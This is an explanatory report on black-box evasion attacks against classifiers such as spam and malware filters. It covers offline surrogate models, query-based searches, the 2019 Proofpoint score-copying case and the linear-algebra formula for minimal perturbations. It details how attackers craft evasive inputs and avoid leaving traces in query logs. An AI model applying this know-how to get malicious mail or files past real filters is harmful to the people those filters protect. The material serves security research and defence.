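# Offline surrogate models in black-box attacks, and how query monitoring detects attackers who lack one

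## What a black-box attacker knows and the two ways to attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, as a spam filter sorts email. An evasion attack is an attempt to make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing the input, not the classifier. For example, a spammer might misspell a telltale word to reach the inbox. Often the attacker cannot look inside the classifier, which makes the attack a black-box attack. The attacker can then work in one of two ways. The first is to build a stand-in classifier, called a surrogate, use it to work out the change, and send the real classifier (the target) only the finished input. The second is to send the target a series of trial inputs and use each answer to choose the next one. The difference matters to whoever runs the target because the request log records the trial inputs but not the work on the surrogate.

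The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), to give the field a common vocabulary. It traces early work on evasion to 1988 and dates the first demonstrations against the simple classifiers in spam filters to 2004, well before anyone fooled a deep neural network with an altered photograph. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, with comments open until December 18, but the draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents. The 2025 edition is still the standard reference for classifiers.

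### A classifier as a score with a threshold

A spam filter first turns an email into a list of numbers x, its features. Suppose there are three features, which count how often the words "free", "winner" and "meeting" occur. The filter computes a score g(x) and compares it with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) defines the label f(x) as −1 (legitimate) if g(x) < 0, and +1 (malicious) otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches.

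Let the filter add 2 points for each "free" and 3 for each "winner", take off 1 for each "meeting", and take 4 off the total:

g(x) = 2·free + 3·winner − 1·meeting − 4

An advertisement with "free" twice and "winner" once scores 4 + 3 − 4 = 3, so it goes to the spam folder. A weighted sum plus a constant always gives a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, which makes the attacker's computation very short. A neural network has a curved boundary, but the scheme is the same.

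### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Now the spammer deletes one "free" and adds "meeting" twice. The score drops to 2 + 3 − 2 − 4 = −1, so the message reaches the inbox. The edited email is an adversarial example, and the edit, (−1, 0, +2), is the perturbation.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. An input x′ is an adversarial example if it is a slightly modified version of a natural input x, with d(x, x′) < ε for some distance measure d, and the classifier f gives the two different labels, f(x) ≠ f(x′). The bound ε is a proxy for the requirement that the change preserve the true class, as when a few altered pixels leave a picture of a dog still showing a dog. That requirement is much harder to write down. NIST's glossary sets no such bound and includes any "modified testing sample that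 induces misclassification or misbehavior".

Researchers measure a perturbation with a norm, and three norms come up again and again:

- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. For the edit above that is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.
- L2 is straight-line length, here √(1 + 0 + 4), or about 2.24.
- L∞ is the largest single change, here 2.

Which norm makes sense depends on how changes hinder the attacker. In a photograph, an attacker can shift every pixel a little without anyone noticing, so a cap on the largest shift (L∞) is natural. In an email, each word the spammer adds or removes can weaken the message, so it makes sense to use L1, which counts those words. Biggio and colleagues likewise describe the spammer's limit as the number of words that can change before the message loses its meaning. Some limits apply in only one direction. In the malicious PDF files that Biggio and colleagues studied, an attacker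 could add content but could not feasibly remove it.

The spammer could have made a smaller edit. Deleting "winner" brings the score to exactly 0, which still counts as spam under the convention above, and adding one "meeting" then lowers it to −1. This perturbation, (0, −1, +1), has an L1 size of 2 instead of 3. A spammer who could read the filter's weights would find it immediately. Biggio and colleagues would object to stopping at −1, because a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch the message again. In their model, the attacker lowers the score as far as possible within a maximum distance from the original input.

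### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute g. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data, a white-box attacker. Full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. A query is one input together with its output. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know a model's design but not its weights.

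The term "black-box" covers attackers who know quite different things. Biggio and colleagues list what an attacker might have: some of the training data, the method for turning emails into features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained weights, or feedback from the classifier. The "limited knowledge" attacker in their experiments knows the features and the type of classifier, and uses that knowledge to train a surrogate. NIST's definitions make this a gray-box attacker, although much of the later literature calls surrogate attacks black-box without comment. In *SoK*, a systematic review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) replace the single scale of knowledge with three separate factors: how detailed the target's answers are, whether the attacker can query it interactively, and how much useful data the attacker has from elsewhere. Their scheme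 suits this report better because the two ways to attack need different resources. Building a surrogate requires data or a suitable model that someone else has already trained, while searching by query requires access to the target.

The model may answer a query with a hard label, which gives only the class, or a soft label, which also gives the class probabilities. Suppose the toy filter converts its score into a spam probability with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Deleting one "free" from the original advertisement lowers the score from 3 to 1 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.73. A spammer who receives soft labels can see that the deletion helped, but one who receives hard labels sees "spam" both times and can't tell. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack score-based if it uses the probabilities or raw scores, and decision-based if it uses only the class. Chen and colleagues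 consider hard labels the most realistic setting and give email as one example, since a user can see whether a message counted as spam but has no direct access to the filter.

Many attackers use neither a surrogate nor a systematic search. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. From 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. The more methodical attacks come largely from research, though some of that research targeted real products. One team trained its own model and used what it learned to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

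### Zero-query attacks

In what Chen and colleagues call a zero-query attack, the spammer does all the work on their own machine before sending anything to the target. They obtain a surrogate filter, can read all its weights, and use a white-box attack on it to produce an edited email. The attack works if the edit that fools the surrogate also fools the target, an effect known as transfer. Attacking the surrogate is easier than attacking the target directly because the method is already known, but success against the target depends on the two models being similar enough.

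*ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, calls the surrogate a "proxy model", and NIST calls it a "substitute model". *ATLAS* defines proxy models as simulating complete access to the target "in a fully offline manner". An attacker can train one on representative data, use the target's answers to copy it, or take an existing model.

The attacker has complete access to the surrogate, but this only simulates access to the target, so what it reveals about the target depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. Chen and colleagues call the method surprisingly effective but acknowledge that it does not always succeed. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) states that transfer attacks, like known black-box attacks in general, have no guarantee of success. A spammer who never queries the target cannot know whether the attack will work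 before sending the real message.

The defender's log contains one entry for the whole attack, which records the finished email and the filter's verdict on it. The drafts and failed attempts stay on the spammer's computer. If the spammer then mails the message to a million addresses, the log fills up with copies, which are evidence of bulk mailing but don't show how the spammer arrived at the wording. Chen and colleagues, whose defence examines request histories, say that such a defence by definition cannot detect zero-query attacks. MITRE describes offline attack preparation as difficult to mitigate for a similar reason.

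### Query-based attacks

A query-based attacker tests inputs on the target itself. The spammer opens an account with the mail provider, sends test messages to it, and checks which folder each one lands in. With hard labels, it often helps to start from an input that already gets the label the attacker wants. The spammer takes a harmless email that reaches the inbox, edits it step by step towards the advertisement, and undoes any step that sends it to the spam folder. Similarly, one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues examine starts from an image of a different class and moves towards the original image for as long as the classifier still gives the wrong label.

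The queries in such a search resemble one another, and Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the attacker can't easily avoid this. First, each step is small, so the next trial lies close to the last one. Second, a bare label carries little information, so the attacker has to test a sample of points around the current trial to estimate which way to move, and the estimate is accurate only if those points are close together.

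Estimates of how many queries an attack needs vary widely. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, whereas Vassilev and colleagues say that recent techniques can succeed with a relatively small number, typically under 1,000. These figures are compatible because the first describes the methods that need the most queries and the second describes those that need the fewest. For text, *SEP-Attack* (2026) judges that query-based methods still need more queries than an attacker could easily make in practice. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) treats the query attacker as limited by both the number of queries and the detail of the answers.

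So the defender's log contains a series of near copies of one email, perhaps hundreds or many thousands, each with the verdict the attacker used to make the next one. MITRE's entry on this kind of attack warns that the victim may be monitoring the interface. In return for this exposure, an attacker whose search succeeds can be certain that the final input works, because the target has already misclassified it.

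### Surrogates built from the target's answers

"Offline" describes how an attacker uses a surrogate, not necessarily how the attacker obtained it. One technique in MITRE's catalogue is to query the target repeatedly and train a separate model using the target's answers as labels. Biggio and colleagues recommend doing this whenever the target's answers are available. The surrogate is supposed to imitate the target, including its mistakes, so the target's labels are more useful for training than the correct ones. The research that Vassilev and colleagues review includes attackers who train the surrogate on queries to the target and others who train several models together without explicitly querying it.

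An attack through a surrogate of the first kind is not strictly zero-query, because the attacker queried the target earlier. The log contains a batch of labelling requests, possibly weeks old, then no queries while the attacker computes, and then the finished email. The labelling requests may look nothing like a search. In Biggio and colleagues' scheme, the attacker gathers samples from the same source as the target's training data. For a spammer, these are ordinary emails, which differ from one another, so a defender looking for near copies of a single message would find little in the batch.

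Attackers can also combine the two routes. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "hybrid attack" for attacks in which a surrogate supplies the first version of the adversarial example and the attacker refines it using the target's answers. The combination can be much stronger than the query search alone. Suya and colleagues added surrogate models to a query attack that had performed worse in a published comparison, and this reversed the result. A hybrid attack still leaves a run of near copies in the log, because the attacker refines the example by querying the target. An attacker who does everything offline and sends only a query or two to check the result leaves almost nothing in the log, and MITRE notes that this kind of check may be hard to detect.

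## How attackers build a surrogate classifier offline

To build a surrogate spam filter, a spammer collects emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, converts them into features, chooses a type of model and trains it. The spammer then tests the model on emails kept out of the training data. All of this can happen on the spammer's own computer, unless the spammer gets the labels by querying the target filter.

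### Data, features and type of model

Attackers can easily find email data to train a surrogate. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) uses SpamAssassin, Enron Spam and TREC 2007, three public collections common in spam research. The TREC collection contains 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails, according to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020). It dates from 2007, so a surrogate trained on it learns the vocabulary of old spam.

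Features are harder, because the surrogate should represent an email in the same way as the target. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* used the SpamAssassin filter's rules for splitting text into words, then recorded a 1 for each word an email contains and a 0 for each word it lacks. An attacker facing a private filter has to guess such rules, unless the target's design reveals them. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector, which has such a design. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), the user's computer extracts the features from a file and uploads only those, so an attacker can read them.

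The attacker may not know the target's type of model either. Proofpoint, for example, publicly lists the kinds of data used to train the detection models in one of its products but withholds the training method. An attacker can try several types of surrogate. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) computes its attacks on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It then repeats the work with a small neural network and with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the toy filter's into a probability, and reaches the same conclusions. An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks detectors of faked images, chooses its final image by the combined score of a group of surrogates.

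Accuracy on held-out emails shows whether the surrogate has learned to recognise spam, but not whether it agrees with the target. Measuring agreement requires the target's verdicts, so an attacker who never queries the target can measure only accuracy.

### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Main cost to the attacker | What the target's operator can see | What the surrogate learns |
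|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own labelled data | Collecting and labelling enough examples | Nothing | The task, without the target's particular mistakes |
| A ready-made public model | Little, if a suitable one exists | Nothing | Whatever its developers trained it to do |
| Scores that the target leaks | Finding the leak and gathering scored examples | The inputs that produced the scores | The target's scores, in fine detail |
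| The target's answers to queries | Fees, query limits and the risk of detection | Every labelling request | The target's decisions, mistakes included |

An attacker who uses a ready-made model as the surrogate doesn't have to train one. Such a model is especially useful if the target's owner started from the same one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested attacks between 60 detectors and found that they transferred better when the surrogate and target shared training data or a backbone, the large general-purpose network on which developers build a detector.

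Eykholt and colleagues argue that attackers have to probe a model before they can evade it, and that defenders neglect this stage even though it is easy to see. In three of the four real or staged attacks they review, the target answered queries by design and nobody discussed monitoring the queries. Their argument is convincing for an attacker who relies on leaked scores or query answers, but it doesn't cover one who already has good labels. The attacker in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples*, for example, has public labelled data, knows the features, and has no access to the target.

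### A surrogate from 100 files (2013)

An early experiment by Biggio and colleagues illustrates how little data a surrogate can need. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, each trained on 500 files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords, which name the kinds of object inside a PDF. The attacker knew the keywords and the type of classifier, but had neither the trained weights nor the training files. To build the surrogate, the attacker took 100 other files and labelled them with the target's verdicts. The true labels gave similar results because the targets classified almost all of those files correctly, so an attacker gains very little by querying such an accurate target for labels.

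The experiment covered three types of classifier. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary to leave a wide gap between the classes. The linear SVM had a flat boundary, and the other used a radial basis function (RBF), which measures closeness to training examples and allows a curved boundary. The third type was a neural network with one hidden layer.

Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for a file x that minimises

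F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here ĝ is the surrogate's score, and d is the L1 distance. The attacker could only add keywords, so d_max is the largest number they may add. The sum runs over n files xᵢ labelled "legitimate". The function k is close to 1 when x is close to xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by h. In this experiment k was e^(−d/h) with h = 10, so a legitimate file 10 keywords away contributes 0.37 and one 50 keywords away contributes less than 0.01. λ sets the weight of this second term.

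Without the second term, the attacker would minimise the surrogate's score alone. The lowest scores may lie in a region where the surrogate had no training files. Nothing constrained its score there, so a low score is a poor guide to how the target would classify the file. The second term pulls the file towards known legitimate ones, where the surrogate is more reliable. Biggio and colleagues call this mimicry. In their example, an attacker alters an image of a handwritten 3 so that a classifier reads it as a 7. The altered image fools the classifier without mimicry but barely resembles a 7, while adding mimicry makes it look like a mixture of the two digits.

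The attacker finds x by gradient descent. The gradient of F lists how fast F changes as each feature increases. At each step the attacker computes the gradient, moves x a short way in the direction that lowers F, and brings x back within the limit if the move exceeded it. The search stops when F hardly changes between steps.

Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM evaded it almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker mostly repeated the keyword with the most favourable weight, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade. Attackers who had only the surrogate did only slightly worse than those with full knowledge.

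The neural network seemed much harder to fool partly because its score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Mimicry gave the search a direction again and made the attack on the network much more successful, both with full knowledge and with a surrogate. It made the attack on the linear SVM less effective, because the search took a less direct path and had to add more keywords.

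The attacker in this experiment used the same features and type of classifier as the target, and files from the same collections. A hundred files were enough under those conditions, but an attacker who has to guess any of the three would probably do worse.

### Labels from the target itself (2017)

Four years later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, dropped most of those conditions. They pointed out that many systems learn from tens of thousands of labelled examples, which an attacker may not have. Their attacker knows only what kind of input the target takes and what kind of answer it gives, and receives hard labels. The method has five steps:

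1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose a model suited to the task.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on them.
5. Generate new images from the old ones, and return to step 3.

Random noise did not work as a source of new images, and surrogates trained on it failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues instead used the surrogate to choose the next questions. For each image x, they computed whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the surrogate's score for the label that the target had given. They then shifted every pixel by a fixed step λ in the direction that raised it:

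x_new = x + λ · sgn(J(x)),

where J(x) is the list of those rates of change and sgn keeps only their signs. The idea is to spend queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, since a few labels there say more about the boundary.

Each round doubles the collection, so n starting images grow to n · 2^ρ after ρ rounds. Starting with 100 images requires 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, the researchers tried extending only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, which reduces the total after six rounds to 800 + 3 · 400 = 2,000 queries. This version also periodically reversed the direction of the step.

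They tested the attack on image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 adversarial examples that each target misclassified. The perturbation changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is a large change, but people could still read the digits.

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic-regression surrogate | Google, neural-network surrogate | Google, logistic-regression surrogate |
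|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 (with both refinements) | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

A logistic regression surrogate did very well against Amazon's service with only 800 queries because the service, as Amazon's documentation indicated, also used logistic regression.

A third service, MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of the examples when the attacker started from 150 images in a standard collection, and 78.72% when the attacker started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The two surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, compared with 94.97% for the target. In a separate test on road signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced examples that fooled the target at least as often as those from two surrogates with 71% accuracy. Choosing a surrogate by its held-out accuracy may therefore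 not give the attacker the most effective one.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's design has limited impact, but their figures only partly support this. Against a target they had trained themselves, eight surrogates with other designs achieved between 43% and 66%, while one with the target's design achieved 76%. The three worst lacked convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. The exact design therefore mattered less than choosing a network suited to images.

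A surrogate can even work better than the target's own gradient. In one test, to harden a target, the researchers trained it on adversarial examples with pixel changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.4. Examples computed directly on the target fooled it 43% of the time, while those computed on a surrogate fooled it 71% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the training, which had flattened the target's score near the training images. This hid the useful directions from a direct attack, much as the flat network did in the PDF experiment, but the surrogate still had them. Training with changes of 0.3 was more effective, cutting the surrogate attack's success rate to 10%.

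Both experiments are old, and their success rates are little evidence of how well the attack would work on current classifiers. The targets at the three services were also handwritten-digit classifiers that the researchers had trained there through their own accounts, not products that anyone relied on. The method needs only hard labels. Unlike a batch of ordinary emails, its queries include near copies, because each generated image differs from its parent by at most 0.1 per pixel at the step size the researchers used. Papernot and colleagues suggest that attackers could spread the queries over many colluding accounts.

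### The copied spam filter at Proofpoint

In 2019 Pearce and Landers, two consultants at Silent Break Security, copied part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter using its scores rather than only hard labels. The filter wrote these scores into each scanned email's header, the block of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the two sent a large number of emails through the service and collected the scores. They published their code as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), to accompany *42* (2019), their talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

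Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could see the scores. If a customer's system accepted a message for a nonexistent address, a later mail server could bounce it back to the sender with the scores still in the header.

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reports that the researchers used one score, "mlxlogscore", as the label. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores meaning safer emails. That range gave the surrogate far more information per email than a hard label could. The surrogate was a neural network that used the words in an email but ignored their order. The researchers then searched it for influential words and found that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised an email's score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it.

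The flaw entered the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634 on March 30, 2020, with a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint replied that the copied engine, MLX, is commonly used alongside a newer one, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service. That service updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so the company believes it can't be copied from a batch of old scores. Proofpoint also said that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that "mlxlogscore" is an interim value the product does not use directly to block spam. It advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses, which stops the bounces, and offered the option of removing the score header.

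Accounts differ on how far the attack got. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the researchers bypassed the live system and that their emails went undetected. MITRE's vulnerability record says only that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores, with the goal of delivering malicious ones. A better score from MLX is good evidence that the surrogate had learned how MLX behaves, but the rest of the product could still have stopped the email. Proofpoint has an obvious interest in playing the case down, but its reply lists every version of the product as affected and says that "the vast majority" of customers use the newer engine, which leaves some who relied on MLX alone.

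### Why a surrogate can mislead its owner

A surrogate can differ from its target because it was trained on different data, but two training runs on the same data can also produce different models. *TransferBreaker* (2026) gave an attacker of speech recognition systems the target's own training data and training procedure, so that only the random starting point differed. The surrogate attack still did less damage than an attack with full access to the target, leaving the target's word error rate (roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words) 8 to 9 points lower.

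A more basic problem is that the surrogate may lack features the target uses. Proofpoint lists the reputation of senders and web addresses among the data behind its current detection models. If the sender's address gives a message away, rewording the message won't help, and a spammer can't learn this from a surrogate that uses only the words of an email.

Preprocessing, which is whatever the target does to an input before classifying it, can also undo an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a perturbation may depend on pixels the target cleans up, smooths or ignores. The attack then works on the surrogate, but the target classifies a different image from the one the attacker designed.

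The toy filter shows why the attacker can't discover such failures offline. The target computes 2·free + 3·winner − 1·meeting − 4. Suppose the spammer's surrogate computes

ĝ(x) = 1·free + 2·winner − 1·meeting − 2.

Both classifiers send the original advertisement, with "free" twice and "winner" once, to the spam folder. The spammer considers either replacing "winner" with "meeting" or keeping the text and adding "meeting" three times. Each edit lowers the surrogate's score to −1, so they look equally good. The target gives the first edit −1 and lets it through, but gives the second 0, which still counts as spam. Adding a fourth "meeting" would have been enough, but the spammer can't learn this from the surrogate.

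Testing on more surrogates makes an attack more likely to work on the target but doesn't guarantee it. *ARMOR++* follows a strict version of the offline rule. The attacker makes every choice using surrogates, and the researchers try the finished image on the target once, only to report the result. Real attackers can also check their results, sometimes through a third party. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) altered a copy of the Petya ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files for money, until it evaded a decision-tree model on the researchers' own machine. The researchers then uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many commercial antivirus products. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40, but the researchers could not have used the decision tree to predict which 19 would miss it.

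## Why a straight decision boundary makes the attack easy to compute

Suppose the attacker's surrogate is linear, like the toy spam filter, with f(x) = w·x + b. Here f is the score, not the label, and a positive score again means "spam". The attacker wants the smallest perturbation δ that brings the score down to zero. A short formula gives this δ exactly. With a neural network, the attacker would have to search for δ and could rarely be sure of having found the smallest one.

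### Deriving the distance to the boundary

Adding δ to the input gives

f(x + δ) = w·(x + δ) + b = f(x) + w·δ.

The perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input x. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest δ that reaches the boundary, where w·δ = −f(x).

The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can produce. In the formal definition, which appears in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), it is the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, so a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ changes the score by at most ‖w‖\* · ‖δ‖. The attacker needs a change of |f(x)|, and therefore

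‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*.

A perturbation of the best possible shape meets this bound exactly, so the right-hand side is the distance from x to the boundary. Both the dual norm and the best shape depend on how the attacker measures size:

- With an L2 budget, the dual norm is also L2. For a δ of fixed length, the effect on the score depends only on the angle between δ and w, and it is greatest when the two lie on the same line. The best perturbation runs straight along w: δ = −f(x) · w/‖w‖₂².
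- With an L∞ budget, the attacker may move every feature by up to ε. Leaving any feature short of ε would waste part of the allowance, so the attacker moves them all by ε, each in the direction that lowers the score. The total effect is ε · ‖w‖₁, which makes L1 the dual norm, and δ = −(f(x)/‖w‖₁) · sgn(w).
- With an L1 budget, the attacker has one total to divide among the features. Each unit spent on feature i changes the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight. The dual norm is L∞, which is the size of that weight.

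Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the result geometrically in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* by growing a shape around x until it touches the boundary. For L∞ the shape is a cube, which meets a tilted plane at a corner, where every feature has changed by the same amount. For L1 it is a diamond with tips on the axes, and only one feature has changed at each tip. For L2 it is a sphere.

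The formula predates research on fooling neural networks. Mangasarian used it in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997) to fit a boundary between two sets of points. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses it to attack groups of linear classifiers and credits a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

### A worked example

For w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and x = (1.5, 0.5, 1), the score is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2. The table shows the smallest perturbation in each norm, along with its size in all three norms.

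| Norm to minimise | Distance | Perturbation | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2/√5.25 = 0.873 | (−0.762, +0.381, −0.190) | 1.333 | 0.873 | 0.762 |
| L∞ | 2/3.5 = 0.571 | (−0.571, +0.571, −0.571) | 1.714 | 0.990 | 0.571 |
| L1 | 2/2 = 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each perturbation lowers the score by exactly 2. The second feature rises in the first two rows because its weight is negative.

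All three perturbations stop on the boundary, where a score of 0 still counts as spam. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore lengthens the finished perturbation by 2%, which here would bring the score to −0.04. An attacker who wants a larger margin can use a whole budget B to lower the score as far as f(x) − B · ‖w‖\*. With an L∞ budget of 1, that is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5.

The formula also applies when the attacker can change only some of the features. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) derives the distance for this case, which differs only in that the dual norm uses just the weights of those features. If the attacker cannot change the first feature in the example, the remaining weights are −1 and 0.5. The L∞ distance then rises from 0.571 to 2/1.5 = 1.333, and the L1 distance from 1 to 2.

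### What linearity makes easier

The gradient of a linear score is w at every input, so the attacker needs to compute it from the surrogate only once. Many attacks instead follow the gradient of the training loss, which measures how badly the classifier predicts the true label. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that for a linear classifier with the standard loss, this gradient is always a multiple of w. It therefore lies on the same line as w, even when the classifier is confident and the gradient becomes very short.

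A linear score also has no local optima, which are points where every small step makes things worse even though a better point exists further away. The score falls at a constant rate up to the boundary and past it. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) notes that gradient descent on linear models quickly finds the global optimum. An attacker who doesn't know the formula would therefore get the same result from a simple search.

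The best direction is also the same for every input on the same side of the boundary. In the example above, the input (1, 0, 0) has a score of 1, so its L∞ distance to the boundary is 1/3.5 = 0.286, but the attacker again lowers the first and third features and raises the second. A spammer could prepare one set of edits for a whole campaign, large enough to move the highest-scoring message across the boundary.

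Real features often have limits. A pixel can't be darker than black, and some words cost a spammer more to lose than others. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, and its value must stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, the attacker has to

minimise Σ cᵢ|δᵢ|, subject to w·(x + δ) + b ≤ 0 and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

If the attacker splits each δᵢ into an increase and a decrease, this becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. It is also easy to solve by hand. The attacker ranks the features by how much the score falls per unit of cost, changes the best one until it reaches its limit, and moves on to the next.

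In the example, suppose the first feature can't go below 1 and each feature costs 1 per unit to change. Lowering the first feature by 0.5 takes the score from 2 to 1, and raising the second by 1 takes it to 0, for a total cost of 1.5. Without that limit, but with the first feature costing 3 per unit, the attacker would raise the second feature by 2, which costs 2, rather than lower the first by 1, which costs 3.

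The problem is still easy to solve with an L2 budget, although it is no longer a linear programme. Croce and Hein (2019) report in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that computing the exact answer for any of the three norms takes about as long as sorting the features, and that the same calculation shows when no permitted change reaches the boundary.

### Edits that the formula does not cover

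The L2 perturbation in the example lowers the first feature by 0.762, which is impossible if that feature counts a word. For the toy filter's advertisement, with weights of 2, 3 and −1 and a score of 3, the L2 formula gives the change (−0.43, −0.64, +0.21). Rounding this to whole words leaves only the deletion of "winner", which, as before, isn't quite enough. The L1 formula gives the same deletion, at a distance of 1, but the smallest edit that works changes two words. When features are whole numbers, the formulas give only a lower bound on the size of the edit needed.

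Attacks on yes/no features are simpler to compute if every change takes the same effort. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, built spam filters on 200 such features, each recording whether an email contains a certain word. An attacker can rank the possible changes by how much each lowers the score, then make them in that order until the score is low enough. This ranking can fail when some changes take more effort than others. The attacker then has a version of the knapsack problem, which is to find the set of indivisible changes that lowers the score enough with the least total effort, and may have to compare combinations.

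Features can also depend on one another. Suppose the third feature in the example rises by one whenever either of the first two does. The attacker can then choose only two numbers, whose effective weights are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. A fixed relationship like this leaves the problem linear, and the derivation in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* covers it. But if a feature is the share of capital letters in an email, the effect of adding one capital depends on the length of the message, so the score is no longer linear in the attacker's edits, even though it is still linear in the features.

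The requirement that the input must still work is the hardest to express mathematically. For malicious PDFs, Demontis and colleagues approximate it by allowing keyword counts only to increase, as in the 2013 experiment, and only up to the highest count in the training data. If the features in the worked example could only increase, only the second would be useful, and the distance would be 2 in every norm. Even a rule like this can't guarantee that the edited file still does what the attacker needs, so the attacker has to run it to check.

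### What the formula means for the defender

A defender who trains a linear classifier can use the same formula to force attackers to make larger changes to their inputs. A linear SVM already does this for L2 attacks, because its training maximises the margin. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) defines the margin as the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, which is also how far an attacker starting from that point would have to move.

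Against an L1 attacker, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the largest weight, so a filter that relies heavily on a few words is easy to fool. Demontis and colleagues compared five support vector machines that differed in how training penalised large weights. They attacked spam filters and malicious PDF detectors, gradually increasing the number of features the attacker could change. The version that penalised the largest weight, and so spread its weights most evenly, kept its accuracy best. However, spreading weights evenly leaves few of them at zero, which makes the classifier slower and harder to interpret. SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, has a linear classifier, so this is a practical choice for some defenders.

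### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each and picks the highest. If every score is linear, a straight boundary separates each pair of classes, and the attacker needs to find the nearest one that borders the current class. For the current class c and another class k, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give its L2 distance as

|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂.

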